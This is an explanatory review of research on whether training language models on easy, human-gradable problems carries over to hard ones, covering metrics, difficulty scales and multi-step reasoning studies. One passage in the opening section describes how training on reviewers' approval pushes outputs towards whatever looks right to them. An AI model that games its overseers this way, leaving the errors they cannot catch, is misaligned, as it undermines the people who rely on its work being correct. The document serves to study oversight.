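# Where training on easy problems fails to carry over to hard ones

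## What easy-to-hard transfer is and what counts as a failure

Easy-to-hard transfer is the performance an AI model gains on hard problems from training only on easier ones, which people can label reliably. A label is a correct answer, or a verdict that a given answer is right or wrong. Much of the literature calls this transfer easy-to-hard generalisation. It matters for scalable oversight, the problem of how to train and supervise AI systems whose work people can no longer judge well. If a model that learned to be accurate on problems people can grade stayed accurate on problems they can't, nobody would have to label the harder ones.

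Published results conflict. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) found that training on easy data was almost as good as training on hard data, while *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found limited transfer on six benchmarks. They disagree partly because they define "hard" differently and use different tests of success.

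### Why train only on what people can grade

A schoolteacher can check that x = 5 solves 3x + 7 = 22 by substituting 5 for x and getting 22. Most teachers can't check a research proof, and sometimes specialists can't either. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in a 166-page proof. Mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) call the text close to unreadable and trust the result mainly because OpenAI also supplied a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. But according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written proof, although Hansen thinks the code does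 reflect a solution.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to write such proofs but has only the schoolteacher to judge them. Training on the teacher's approval would reward proofs that look right to a schoolteacher. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe how training pushes the output towards whatever reviewers approve, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. In their view, developers can either improve the judgement itself, for example by splitting a task into parts that people can check, or train on easier tasks and rely on the model to generalise to harder ones.

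Easy training has practical attractions too. Hard labels cost more and contain more mistakes; Hase and colleagues cite specialised physics questions on which people with or working towards a PhD got as many as 40% wrong. They also corrupted labels on purpose, always spoiling twice as large a share of the hard ones, and tested the model on college science questions. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, the easy set was the better training material for the hard questions. Clean easy labels can therefore be worth having even where hard labels exist. (Weak-to-strong generalisation is a different proposal, in which a weaker supervisor gives unreliable labels on the hard problems themselves.)

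### The parts of an experiment

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) starts with easy problems that have labels, hard problems that don't, and a pretrained language model, which has learned from a large body of text and had no further training. The zero-shot baseline is the model's score on the hard problems with no task examples and no further training.

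Researchers can then fine-tune the model on the easy problems, adjusting its weights until its answers fit the labels. They can also leave the weights unchanged and put a few solved easy problems in the prompt, before the new problem, as in-context examples. Or they can train a probe, which is a small classifier, on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output), for instance to tell true statements from false ones.

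A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to choose among answers or to train another model. This training usually uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries answers and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that score well. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) builds on the idea that evaluating a solution is easier than producing one. A reward model trained on easy problems might therefore be able to grade answers to hard problems that a model with the same training cannot solve.

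Ten school questions can help a model with college physics even though they contain none. Hase and colleagues favour elicitation as the explanation, meaning that the training brings out knowledge or skill the model already has, without adding any. To check whether the examples merely show the model the format of the test, they wrote prompts in the same layout with trivial questions, such as what people use to wash dishes. Scores on the hard questions varied with the difficulty of the examples, which format alone would not explain. If elicitation is the right explanation, easy examples cannot help with hard questions that require something the model never learned.

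### Hard to solve and hard to check

A competition problem with an answer key is hard to solve but easy to check, because anyone can compare a final answer with the key. Anyone can write a verdict on whether a set of experiments shows a new AI system to be safe, but it may be very difficult to find out whether that verdict is right.

Bowkis and colleagues separate crisp tasks, on which experts reliably agree about the correct answer, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to check. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to write down the rule they use. Fuzzy tasks are a problem when human judgement on them is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety research contains many such tasks.

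Formal proof moves most of the checking from people to a computer, but people still have to do some of it. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, is sound. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists accepted the proof after examining the Lean code, but said of the 1,147-page written version that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the committee (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) writes that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly weaker than the one announced, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the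 submission passed. A critical blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the official statement of the problem excludes this kind of existence proof, an objection that rerunning the code would not settle.

Experiments on transfer mostly use problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, because researchers have to score the answers. Canavan and colleagues point out that the labels they use for scoring would not exist for real tasks beyond human ability. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions, for which almost no amount of human effort yields reliable labels.

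### Supervision gap recovered

A common yardstick, which Hase and colleagues introduced, is the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are scores on the same kind of hard test problems. "Easy" is the score after training on easy problems, "Hard" is the score after training on hard ones, and "Unsupervised" is the zero-shot baseline. A value of 100% means that easy training works as well as hard training, and 0% means that it works no better than no training. If hard training helps, a negative value means that easy training lowered the score below the baseline.

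Suppose a model scores 50 at baseline, 54 after easy training and 55 after hard training. Easy training has gained four of the five available points, so the SGR is 80%. If the true score after easy training is 53, the SGR is 60%, and if it is 55, the SGR is 100%. A one-point error in that score changes the SGR by 20 percentage points because only five points separate the baseline from hard training.

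Errors of that size are common. Hase and colleagues had 603 college-level questions, and a score near 55% on that many questions has a standard error of about two points, although comparing conditions on the same questions cancels part of it. Their 95% intervals for one model, Llama-2-70b with in-context examples, show the effect on the SGR. It was 0.96 ± 0.10 on ARC (school science questions sorted by grade), 0.97 ± 0.59 from high-school to college science, and 0.72 ± 0.93 on StrategyQA (trivia questions that require combining several facts). The StrategyQA interval includes both the possibility that easy training hurts and the possibility that it beats hard training.

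The ratio also uses performance after hard training as the upper limit. Sun and colleagues declined to use measures of this kind because models trained only on easier problems sometimes outperformed models trained on the whole range. When hard training brings no gain, the denominator is zero and the SGR is undefined.

### Three verdicts that are easy to confuse

Failed transfer can mean that easy training brought no gain over the zero-shot baseline, that it brought less gain than hard training would have, or that the final score is too low to be useful. Papers differ in what they measure. Kordi and colleagues report the gain over the baseline, Hase and colleagues report the supervision gap recovered (SGR), and Sun and colleagues report mainly the scores themselves.

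The invented cases below show how the verdicts come apart, with 80% correct as the bar for use.

| Zero-shot | After easy training | After hard training | Gain over baseline? | Share of hard training's gain (SGR) | Good enough to use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 28 | yes, 19 points | 83% | no |
| 90 | 90 | 94 | no | 0% | yes |
| 70 | 82 | 94 | yes, 12 points | 50% | yes |

The top row resembles a real result from Hase and colleagues, who tested Llama-2-70b on school arithmetic problems that take six to eleven steps. The model solved about 24% of them when the examples in its prompt took two or three steps, and about 28% when the examples were as long as the test problems. The SGR was 79%, even though the model got about three in four problems wrong. Its answers may still be useful to a program that can discard the wrong ones, but they are of little use to someone who cannot tell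 which are right, which is the situation that concerns oversight researchers.

### Scales of difficulty

The difficulty gap is the difference in difficulty between the training problems and the test problems, and it is meaningful only on a specified scale. Human scales are based on what people find hard, such as the school grade at which pupils meet a question, an expert's rating, or the number of steps in a worked solution. Hase and colleagues used six such measures, including the length of the question and of the answer. Their seventh measure was based on a group of smaller models' confidence in the right answer, with lower confidence indicating a harder problem. The measures correlated only weakly with one another.

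Kordi and colleagues built a model-based scale from a public leaderboard that records which questions thousands of language models got right. For one set of 1,319 arithmetic problems they had results from 5,870 models. They analysed these with the Rasch model, a standard tool of educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−β))

Here θ is the solver's ability and β is the item's difficulty. When θ−β is 2, the solver has about an 88% chance of a correct answer; at 0 the chance is 50%, and at −2 about 12%. A fitting procedure estimates all the θ and β values together from the whole table of right and wrong answers, so a question that only strong models get right ends up with a high β. Only the difference between θ and β matters, which makes the scale relative to the solvers who took the test. Kordi and colleagues then sorted each dataset into ten bins of equal size, trained on one bin at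 a time and tested on the others.

Human and model-based scales agree poorly. The rank correlation between the number of solution steps and Rasch difficulty was 0.49 for the school arithmetic problems and −0.08 for a set of competition mathematics problems, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Kordi and colleagues conclude that human measures are ill suited to studying language models. That conclusion is a little too strong for oversight, because human difficulty determines which problems people can label. But a gap of several school years may be small for the model, and two experiments that both go "from easy to hard" may have tested quite different things. The Rasch scale measures only how hard an item is to solve. Someone has to mark every answer before the scale can be fitted, so it can't give a difficulty value (β) to a problem that nobody can check.

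Transfer can weaken just because the difficulty gap grows, with training helping less on problems much harder than the training set than on those close to it in difficulty. Hard problems can also require knowledge or skills that easy ones don't, including the ability to carry out many steps without error. Labels on easy problems can also reward a shortcut, a rule that gives the right labels on the training problems for reasons that don't hold on harder ones.

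## How transfer weakens as the difficulty gap grows

Training on easy problems usually helps most on problems slightly harder than the training set, and less as the gap widens. Researchers disagree about how quickly the benefit runs out. Hase and colleagues found that it lasted across a difficulty gap of several school grades. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, and later Kordi and colleagues found that training helped mainly on problems close to its own level.

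### Easy training at its best

Hase and colleagues obtained the strongest positive result in 2024, with models that are now several generations old. They mainly used the base version of Llama-2-70b, which was pretrained but not trained further. They also tried smaller Llama-2 models, Mixtral-8x7b and Qwen-72b.

Each of the four question sets was divided into easy and hard questions. On ARC, for example, easy questions came from grades 3 to 5 and hard ones from grade 8. On the trivia set StrategyQA, easy questions required combining one or two facts and hard ones four or five. On the science test, easy questions were high-school level and hard ones college level, both covering mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science.

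Hase and colleagues' lightest form of training was to put eight or ten solved questions in the prompt. They also trained probes and fine-tuned models with QLoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. For the probes and QLoRA, they used only 160 training questions, because a larger set would have left too few hard questions for the test.

With solved questions in the prompt, the supervision gap recovered (SGR) was between 70% and 100% in all six main comparisons. With QLoRA, it stayed in that range on three of the four question sets, all except school arithmetic. Model size made little difference. On the college questions, SGR was near 100% for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

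Hase and colleagues could not check whether the test questions were in the models' pretraining data. If Llama-2 had memorised some of the hard answers, the easy examples may have helped it recall those answers rather than solve the problems. Kordi's team has the same concern about its own tests.

### From third grade to college

Hase and colleagues widened the gap by replacing the high-school examples with much easier ones from ARC, while keeping the college science test. With 8th-grade examples in the prompt, Llama-2-70b got 74% of the benefit it got from college examples, as measured by SGR. With 3rd-grade examples, it got 57%.

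High-school examples gave 97% and 8th-grade examples gave 74%, but some of that drop may come from the change in subject matter and not only from the lower difficulty. The high-school questions covered the same five subjects as the test, including mathematics and computer science, while the 8th-grade questions came from ARC, which contains only school science. The comparison between 8th and 3rd grade is cleaner because both sets of examples come from ARC.

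The difference is also small when counted in questions. Over the high-school and college questions combined, ten examples raised Llama-2-70b's score from 48.3% to 56.8%, a gain of 8.5 points. If hard training produced about the same gain on the college questions alone, a fall of 17 percentage points in SGR corresponds to about 1.5 points of accuracy, or roughly nine of the 603 questions, which chance could easily produce. Hase and colleagues write only that performance "may begin to decline" once the gap is large enough. They saw some decline with their other training methods too. On most of their other scales, easy examples did only slightly worse than medium ones.

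### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues could examine the gap in smaller steps because their Rasch scale gives every problem its own difficulty. To check the scale, they refitted it with a random quarter of the leaderboard models, and the order of the problems hardly changed (the rank correlation with the original order was at least 0.998). They also tested two newer Qwen3 models, whose answers had not been used to build the scale, and accuracy fell steadily from the easy bins to the hard ones.

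Kordi and colleagues then fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion. All seven were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had already trained them to follow instructions and answer questions. Each training run made five passes through a single bin and updated all the model's weights. They left that bin out of the test because the model had already seen the answers.

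The gains were mostly in the difficulty bins next to the training bin and shrank with distance. On problems much easier or much harder than those it trained on, the model often did worse than it had without training. Larger models scored higher overall, but their gains shrank in much the same way.

Results differed across the six benchmarks, which also range widely in size. The table gives the number of problems per bin and the standard error of a score near 50% on that many problems, which is roughly how much the score varies by chance.

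| Benchmark | Kind of problem | Problems per bin | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 117 | 5 points |
| BBH | Many kinds of reasoning task that models found hard | 525 | 2 points |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic in words | 132 | 4 points |
| MATH | Competition mathematics, hardest of five levels only | 132 | 4 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 1,203 | 1 point |
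| MuSR | Questions about long stories, such as murder mysteries | 76 | 6 points |

MMLU-Pro gives the clearest evidence because its bins are by far the largest. After training on the easiest bin, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did well on the neighbouring easy bins, but its results worsened quickly from the sixth bin onwards. On BBH, training on the hardest bins lowered scores on the easy ones. On GSM8K, the Qwen models carried over a moderate part of their gains, whereas the Llama models showed no gain on most bins. On ARC, training had almost no effect, whichever bin Kordi and colleagues used.

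### Competition mathematics and chess

Ding and colleagues built a similar test in 2024, based partly on human results. They collected six sets of problems and gave each problem a difficulty between 0 and 1. For competition mathematics, they started from the percentage of contestants who solved each problem. For programming contests and chess puzzles, they used Glicko-2, a system for rating players, and treated each attempt as a game between the person and the problem. For the other three sets, GSM8K, ARC and Winogrande (a test of common sense), they used the answers of leaderboard models.

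Ding and colleagues also asked fifty students which of two problems was harder, using 100 pairs from each of the three model-based sets and five students per pair. The majority agreed with the estimated difficulties on 94% of the GSM8K pairs, 74% of the ARC pairs and 73% of the Winogrande pairs. These figures probably overstate how well difficulty for models matches difficulty for people, because the researchers had searched for the subset of leaderboard models whose ranking came closest to the human one and ignored pairs whose estimated difficulties were too close together.

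For the transfer experiments, the researchers divided the training problems into seven difficulty levels. They fine-tuned one model on each level and one on a random mixture of the same size, then compared the models on test problems across the full range of difficulty. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo for school arithmetic and competition mathematics, with 425 competition problems per level. For chess, they used small GPT-2 models trained on records of real games, with about 10,000 puzzles per level.

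In Ding and colleagues' plots, results were best where the training and test problems were about equally difficult, a pattern they call a "generalization ridge". The ridge was wider in chess, so training at one level helped across a larger range of difficulty. On the two kinds of mathematics, training on the harder levels gave much worse results than training on the mixture of levels.

The mixture is a demanding comparison because it contains problems from every level, so some are always close in difficulty to the test problem. A model trained on one level can score well below the mixture-trained model and still improve on its own zero-shot score. So the ridge shows which training level works best for a given test level, but not whether training on a distant level is useless. Ding and colleagues usually trained only one model on a mixture per dataset, so an unusually good or bad run would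 have shifted the comparison for all seven levels.

### Two ways of scoring the same transfer

Hase and colleagues report SGR, the share of the gain from training on hard problems that training on easy ones recovers, while Kordi and colleagues report the gain over the zero-shot baseline. If easy and hard training each raised accuracy from 60% to 61%, SGR would indicate complete transfer, but the gain over the baseline would indicate almost none.

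Something similar explains the results on ARC. In Hase and colleagues' experiment, ten examples of mixed difficulty raised the score on the full set from 85.9% zero-shot to 91.8%, and easy examples produced nearly all of that gain. In the ten-bin experiment, by contrast, even training on a neighbouring bin added almost nothing. The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning at any level of difficulty would have helped these models little on ARC, so the flat result is poor evidence that easy training in particular fails to carry over.

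The choice of measure does not explain the results on MMLU-Pro. An exact SGR requires a score on hard problems after training on other problems of the same difficulty, and Kordi and colleagues did not hold out any problems within a bin. The best substitute is the score after training on a neighbouring bin. That training helped, while training on a distant bin did not, so an SGR calculated this way would also be low.

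### Base models have more to gain

Llama-2-70b solved 4.8% of the school arithmetic problems zero-shot and 56.2% with eight solved examples in the prompt. A gain that large from eight examples must come mostly from eliciting ability the model already had. Part of it probably comes from showing a base model how to work through the problem and finish with an answer, which easy examples can do about as well as hard ones. An instruction-tuned model needs much less of this help.

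The starting point has a strong effect on SGR. In the earlier invented case with scores of 5%, 24% and 28%, SGR was 83%. If an instruction-tuned model started at 22% instead of 5% and had the same scores after easy and hard training, SGR would fall to 33%, even though easy training produced an equally good model in both cases.

This could account for much of the disagreement, but it remains a conjecture, since neither team ran the same ten-bin test on both a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The results of Ding and colleagues fit the idea loosely. The ridge was narrower for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is instruction-tuned, than for the chess models, which are not. But the chess experiment also used a different task, much smaller models and far more training data.

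### Fewer levels and different scales

Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies overestimated transfer because they divided problems into only two or three groups, so the "easy" and "hard" problems were close in difficulty. This is true of some earlier comparisons. High school and college are adjacent levels, and SGR fell when Hase and colleagues trained on 3rd grade problems instead of high school ones.

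On other scales, the easy and hard groups were far apart. For question length, answer length and the model-based measure, Hase and colleagues set the limits at the 30th and 70th percentiles and left out everything between them. That is close to training on the lowest three of ten bins and testing on the highest three, which are at least five bins apart, and SGR was still high. The explanation is at best partial until it is tested directly by merging the ten bins into three and repeating the training.

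Kordi and colleagues also blame human scales of difficulty, which agree poorly with their own model-based scale. Most of the rank correlations lay between −0.3 and 0.3. The highest was 0.56, for answer length on the competition problems, but on MMLU-Pro the correlation for answer length was −0.28. The mismatch also shows in individual questions. The easiest MMLU-Pro bin contains a college question about an enzyme that moves a nitrogen group from one molecule to another, while the hardest contains a high-school question about how many voters a pollster must ask to keep the margin of error below 2.5%.

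The mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for models could make transfer look better than it is. A training set that is easy for people may contain many problems that are hard for models, so the training covers much of the difficulty range.

Two results count against this as the main explanation. Hase and colleagues also found a high SGR with their model-based measure, and Ding and colleagues found the ridge on competition mathematics, where difficulty was based on human contestants' success rates. Changing the scale did not reverse the result in either study. Neither test is perfect, because the model-based measure relied on only four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and contestants' success rates are a finer measure than school grades.

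### Small bins, heavy training and faulty labels

A bin of 117 ARC questions may be too small to learn from. Kordi and colleagues also tried two benchmarks with fewer than 55 problems per bin but left them out of the main results because the models showed no meaningful learning. The bins for MuSR (76 problems) and ARC are not much larger. Small bins also make the scores noisy, and because the team fixed the random seed, the variation between training runs is unknown. But the gains would not fall next to the training bin in model after model by chance, and the large bins of MMLU-Pro show the same pattern.

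The training was also much heavier than in the earlier study. Hase and colleagues used QLoRA and typically updated a small set of added weights 12 times. In the later study, five passes through the data in batches of eight come to about 75 updates of the whole model for an ARC bin and about 750 for an MMLU-Pro bin. Such training can damage abilities the model already had.

When Kordi and colleagues trained models on the answers or solutions supplied with the competition problems, every model fell well below its zero-shot score. They therefore had two of the models, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, write their own solutions, and replaced the supplied solutions with the correct ones. This remedy suggests that the style of the supplied solutions caused the drop, since the problems and their difficulty stayed the same. They rewrote the answers only for this benchmark, so style may also explain some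 of the negative results on other benchmarks, though nobody can tell from these experiments how many. A limit of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer may also have contributed to the drop, since worked solutions to competition problems are often longer.

General damage would lower scores in all the bins, so it can explain why some results fall below the baseline, but not why they get worse with distance from the training bin.

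Wrong answer keys are another possible cause. When a key is wrong, models that answer correctly are marked wrong, so the problem can end up in the hardest bin. One question in that bin, from a 3rd-grade test, asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got it wrong according to the key, which makes the item look suspect. Kordi and colleagues checked samples from the hardest bins by hand and found no systematic mislabelling. In GSM8K they found five wrong labels, less than 4% of the bin. Errors on that scale could hide a gain of a few points on the hardest problems, but they could not cause a decline that begins in the middle of the difficulty range.

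### Training methods

Kordi and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the answers it is given. The 2026 paper *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* examined whether the training method matters. Models trained on problems about small graphs, with at most 14 nodes and edges in total, were then tested on larger ones. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on the larger graphs. The comparison is direct but covers only one artificial family of problems.

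Other methods can work across a very wide gap. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) examines on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's assessment of them. One group of students trained on school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, and another on advanced problems rated above 8 on a difficulty scale from 1 to 9. Their final average scores differed by less than two points, and both groups generally scored lower than students trained on a more varied mixture. This is encouraging for training on easy problems, but the teacher model provides guidance that a person with an answer key could not. The scores are also averages over several tests, so they do not measure performance on hard problems alone. Reinforcement learning sometimes works better with easier problems too. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a small model did better on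 fairly hard competition problems after training without the hardest ones.

Supervised fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation either, because Hase and colleagues used a form of it, QLoRA, and obtained a high SGR on three of their four question sets.

### The amount of data

The best difficulty for training also depends on the number of problems. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided two collections of mathematics problems into thirds by the length of the worked solution, then trained the same small model on each third and gave it the same test. The medium third was best in one collection (68.3%, against 61.1% for the easy third and 61.7% for the hard), and the easy third was best in the other (71.7%, against 70.1% and 69.0% for the other two thirds).

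They then varied the number of training problems from 1,000 to 128,000. With few problems, fairly easy ones worked best, but the best difficulty rose as the number grew. Adding more easy problems also stopped helping sooner than adding more hard ones.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues used a program that generates arithmetic word problems with a chosen number of operations. They first trained a model on problems with 2 to 8 operations to teach it the task. Then they fine-tuned copies of it on problems with 6, 10 or 14 operations and tested them on problems with 2 to 20. Training on the easier problems improved results on easy test problems and lowered them on harder ones. When the training problems were very hard and there were too few of them, scores fell at every level, which resembles what happened on BBH after training on the hardest bins. More data improved the scores of models trained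 on hard problems when they were tested on hard problems, but it did little for models trained on easy ones.

Liu and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound from learning theory. With high probability,

test loss − training loss ≤ G_gen + G_ext + ε

Loss is a measure of error, and ε is a remainder that shrinks as the data grow. The other two terms are of the order

G_gen ~ √(K/n)  and  G_ext ~ TV

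Here n is the number of training problems, and K measures how far training has moved the model from its pretrained state. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 for the same distribution to 1 for no overlap. Hard training problems probably require larger changes to the model, which raises K, but they resemble the hard test problems more closely, which lowers TV. A larger n reduces the first term but does not change the second. On this account, collecting more easy problems helps a model master easy problems but does not reduce the difference between those problems and the hard ones.

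The bound is more useful for organising the results than for predicting them. Liu and colleagues call their use of it interpretive, because the mathematics does not imply that harder problems must increase K. The bound is also uninformative in the case that matters most for oversight, where every test problem is harder than every training problem. The two sets then do not overlap, so TV is 1 whether the gap is one school year or ten, and the bound allows any loss up to the maximum.

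The decline across the ten bins could come partly from differences in the kind of task, not only in difficulty. BBH contains many kinds of task, and if one kind fills the easy bins and another the hard ones, a model trained on the easy bins is practising a different task, not just an easier version of the same one. Kordi and colleagues, for instance, place a short true-or-false logic expression in the easiest bin. Exam questions in many subjects could be divided between easy and hard bins in a similar way. Liu and colleagues generated a single kind of problem and changed only the number of operations, and training on easy problems still failed to carry over to harder ones. They tested only 50 problems at each level, so the individual scores are rough, but the decline does not seem to need a change of subject, at least where the extra difficulty consists of extra steps.

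## Hard problems that need longer chains of steps

A computer program can generate problems with any chosen number of steps and supply the right answer to each. Researchers can then train a model on short problems and score it on long ones without human labels. They use the term "length generalisation" for success on problems longer than any in the training set.

A model can fail on long problems because a small chance of error at each step compounds over many steps. The error rate per step can also rise when a problem is longer than any the model trained on.

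### Compounding error

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step spoils the answer. Its chance of completing n steps is then

P(correct) = pⁿ

At 98% accuracy per step, a chain of 5 steps succeeds about 90% of the time, a chain of 50 steps about 36%, and a chain of 200 steps less than 2%. Small improvements per step make a large difference to long chains:

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
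|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 36% | 1.8% |
| 99.8% | 99% | 90% | 67% |
| 99.98% | 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

Short problems are a poor test of how well a model will do on long ones. Models with 99.8% and 99.98% accuracy per step differ by less than one percentage point on 5-step problems but by 29 points on 200-step problems. A developer who can grade only the short problems would have trouble telling the two models apart.

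The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. Real errors often cluster. If a model misreads the rules in one problem out of ten and otherwise makes no mistakes, it scores 90% however many steps the problems take.

It also assumes that the model never corrects itself. A model that finds and repairs nine out of ten of its errors cuts its error rate from 2% to 0.2%, which moves it from the top row of the table to the middle one. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, include recovery in their analysis. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong when everything before it was right, and c the chance that a step brings a wrong calculation back to the right value. If both stay constant, the chance sₙ of being right after n steps is

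sₙ = (1 − ε) · sₙ₋₁ + c · (1 − sₙ₋₁)

As n grows, sₙ approaches c / (c + ε). If ε is 2%, the model is right about 90% of the time on very long chains when c is 18%, and about half the time when c is 2%. Dziri and colleagues argue that c is usually tiny, because a model working from a wrong number reaches the right one only by luck, so failure on long chains is almost certain. Their argument is reasonable for a model that writes each step once, but less so for one that rereads its work. Rereading doesn't help, though, if the model repeats the same mistake.

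### Matching familiar fragments

Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, the leading OpenAI models of the time, on three tasks: multiplying whole numbers, solving logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list so that their sum was as large as possible and no two were adjacent. The researchers represented each calculation as a graph with a node for every intermediate result, so they could measure how many steps depended on one another and check each step separately.

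Models that had not been trained on the tasks fell from nearly perfect accuracy to nearly zero as the problems grew. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, and it became almost perfect on the sizes in its training set but did very badly on larger ones. The result was the same when they trained it to write out every intermediate step, and when they kept training it long after its score had stopped improving, which cost $50,000 for one run.

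To find out why, Dziri and colleagues looked for pieces of each test calculation in the training data. Those pieces turned up much more often when the model had answered correctly than when it had not. This suggests that the model was matching familiar fragments and had not learned a general method. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and common fragments may also be easier.

When the model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size it had not trained on, 82.3% of its correct final answers followed written work that contained at least one error, so the written steps cannot have produced those answers. Some parts of a product are also easy to guess. The last digit, for example, depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, but shortcuts like this don't help with the middle digits.

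Errors also built up as the compounding formula predicts. In most wrong steps, the model performed the correct operation on wrong inputs carried forward from an earlier mistake.

### Depth, width and order

*MathGAP* (Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in 2024, generates arithmetic word problems and separates several ways a problem can grow. It represents each solution as a tree with the stated facts at the leaves and the answer at the root. The tree's width is the number of stated facts, and its depth is the largest number of steps between a fact and the answer.

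For example, "Ana has 4 pens, Ben has 3 more than Ana, and Cal has 2 more than Ben" gives three facts, and finding Cal's total takes two steps, so the tree has width 3 and depth 2. This problem is linear because each step needs at most one result from an earlier step. In a nonlinear problem, some steps combine two such results, so the solver has to remember one while working out the other.

The team tested five models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, on sets of 400 problems. Accuracy generally fell as the trees grew deeper or wider. Llama 3 70B was almost perfect on linear problems up to ten steps deep but did worse when it had to add up 7 to 11 quantities in a single step. On nonlinear problems, every model's accuracy fell towards zero by depth 6. Nonlinear problems were usually harder than linear ones with the same number of facts.

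Opedal and colleagues also varied the solved examples in the prompt. Each prompt had no examples, only one-step examples, a range of examples all easier than the test problem, or examples as complex as the test problem. The mixed range usually worked better than one-step examples alone. Surprisingly, examples as complex as the test problem did not always beat having no examples. When even those examples don't help, we can conclude little about transfer from poor results with easy examples, as on ARC. The shallower nonlinear problems are more informative because equally complex examples usually helped there, while easier ones helped only in some cases.

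Later models did much better, partly because they could write more. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. On nonlinear problems of depth 7, which contain 170 stated facts each, o1-preview solved 0.25% with a limit of 4,096 output tokens and 76.5% with a limit of 10,000, so the low score was due more to the output limit than to the model's ability.

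The researchers then shuffled the sentences in 100 of the depth-7 problems and raised the token limit to 25,000. Accuracy dropped to 5% for o1-preview and 11% for DeepSeek-R1. Shuffling makes the next useful fact harder to find without changing the number of steps or the answer, so the number of steps was not the only source of difficulty.

### Running the same network for longer

Some networks trained on short problems have solved much longer ones, with help from their design or their training. One approach is to let the network do more computation on harder problems. An ordinary feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed number of layers. A recurrent network applies the same layers repeatedly, so users can run it for more rounds on longer problems than it needed for the short ones in training.

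In 2021, researchers compared the two designs on strings of zeros and ones, where the network had to compute a running total at every position. Both trained on 32-digit strings and got more than 99% of new strings of that length right. On longer strings, recurrent networks did better when they ran for extra rounds. Much deeper feed-forward networks, with up to 528 layers, still did worse than the recurrent ones. The best of them got 53% of 40-digit strings and 27% of 44-digit strings right.

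Longer strings seem to require more rounds. Recurrent networks trained with ten rounds on 44-digit strings solved every 16-digit test string after only four rounds. Running more rounds suits tasks that a solver can finish by repeating one operation, but it helps less when each stage requires a different kind of work.

### Learning from clean and varied solutions

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, got good results on longer problems from a standard model design by controlling the training data. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on generated school mathematics problems, so they knew it had never seen any longer than the training limit. One version, trained on problems with up to 15 operations, solved 91.8% of problems with 20 operations and 76.8% of those with 23. Another, trained on up to 21 operations, solved 82.8% of problems with 32.

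In some respects, the data made generalising to longer problems as easy as possible. Every training solution followed one fixed format, contained only the necessary steps in a valid order, and did one operation at a time. The numbers were all integers from 0 to 22, so the arithmetic was easy. The test problems were about as long in tokens as the training problems, so only the reasoning was longer. The problems were also too varied for a small model to memorise, since the set with up to 21 operations had at least 90 trillion possible solution patterns.

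Compounding error explains only a small part of the decline. On problems with exactly 15 operations, the first model scored 99.1%. If errors are independent, that is about one error in 1,700 operations, and the same rate would give a score of 98.6% at 23 operations. The model actually scored 76.8%, which implies about one error in 90 operations. It became much less reliable at single operations once the problems went beyond the training range, even though each operation was no harder.

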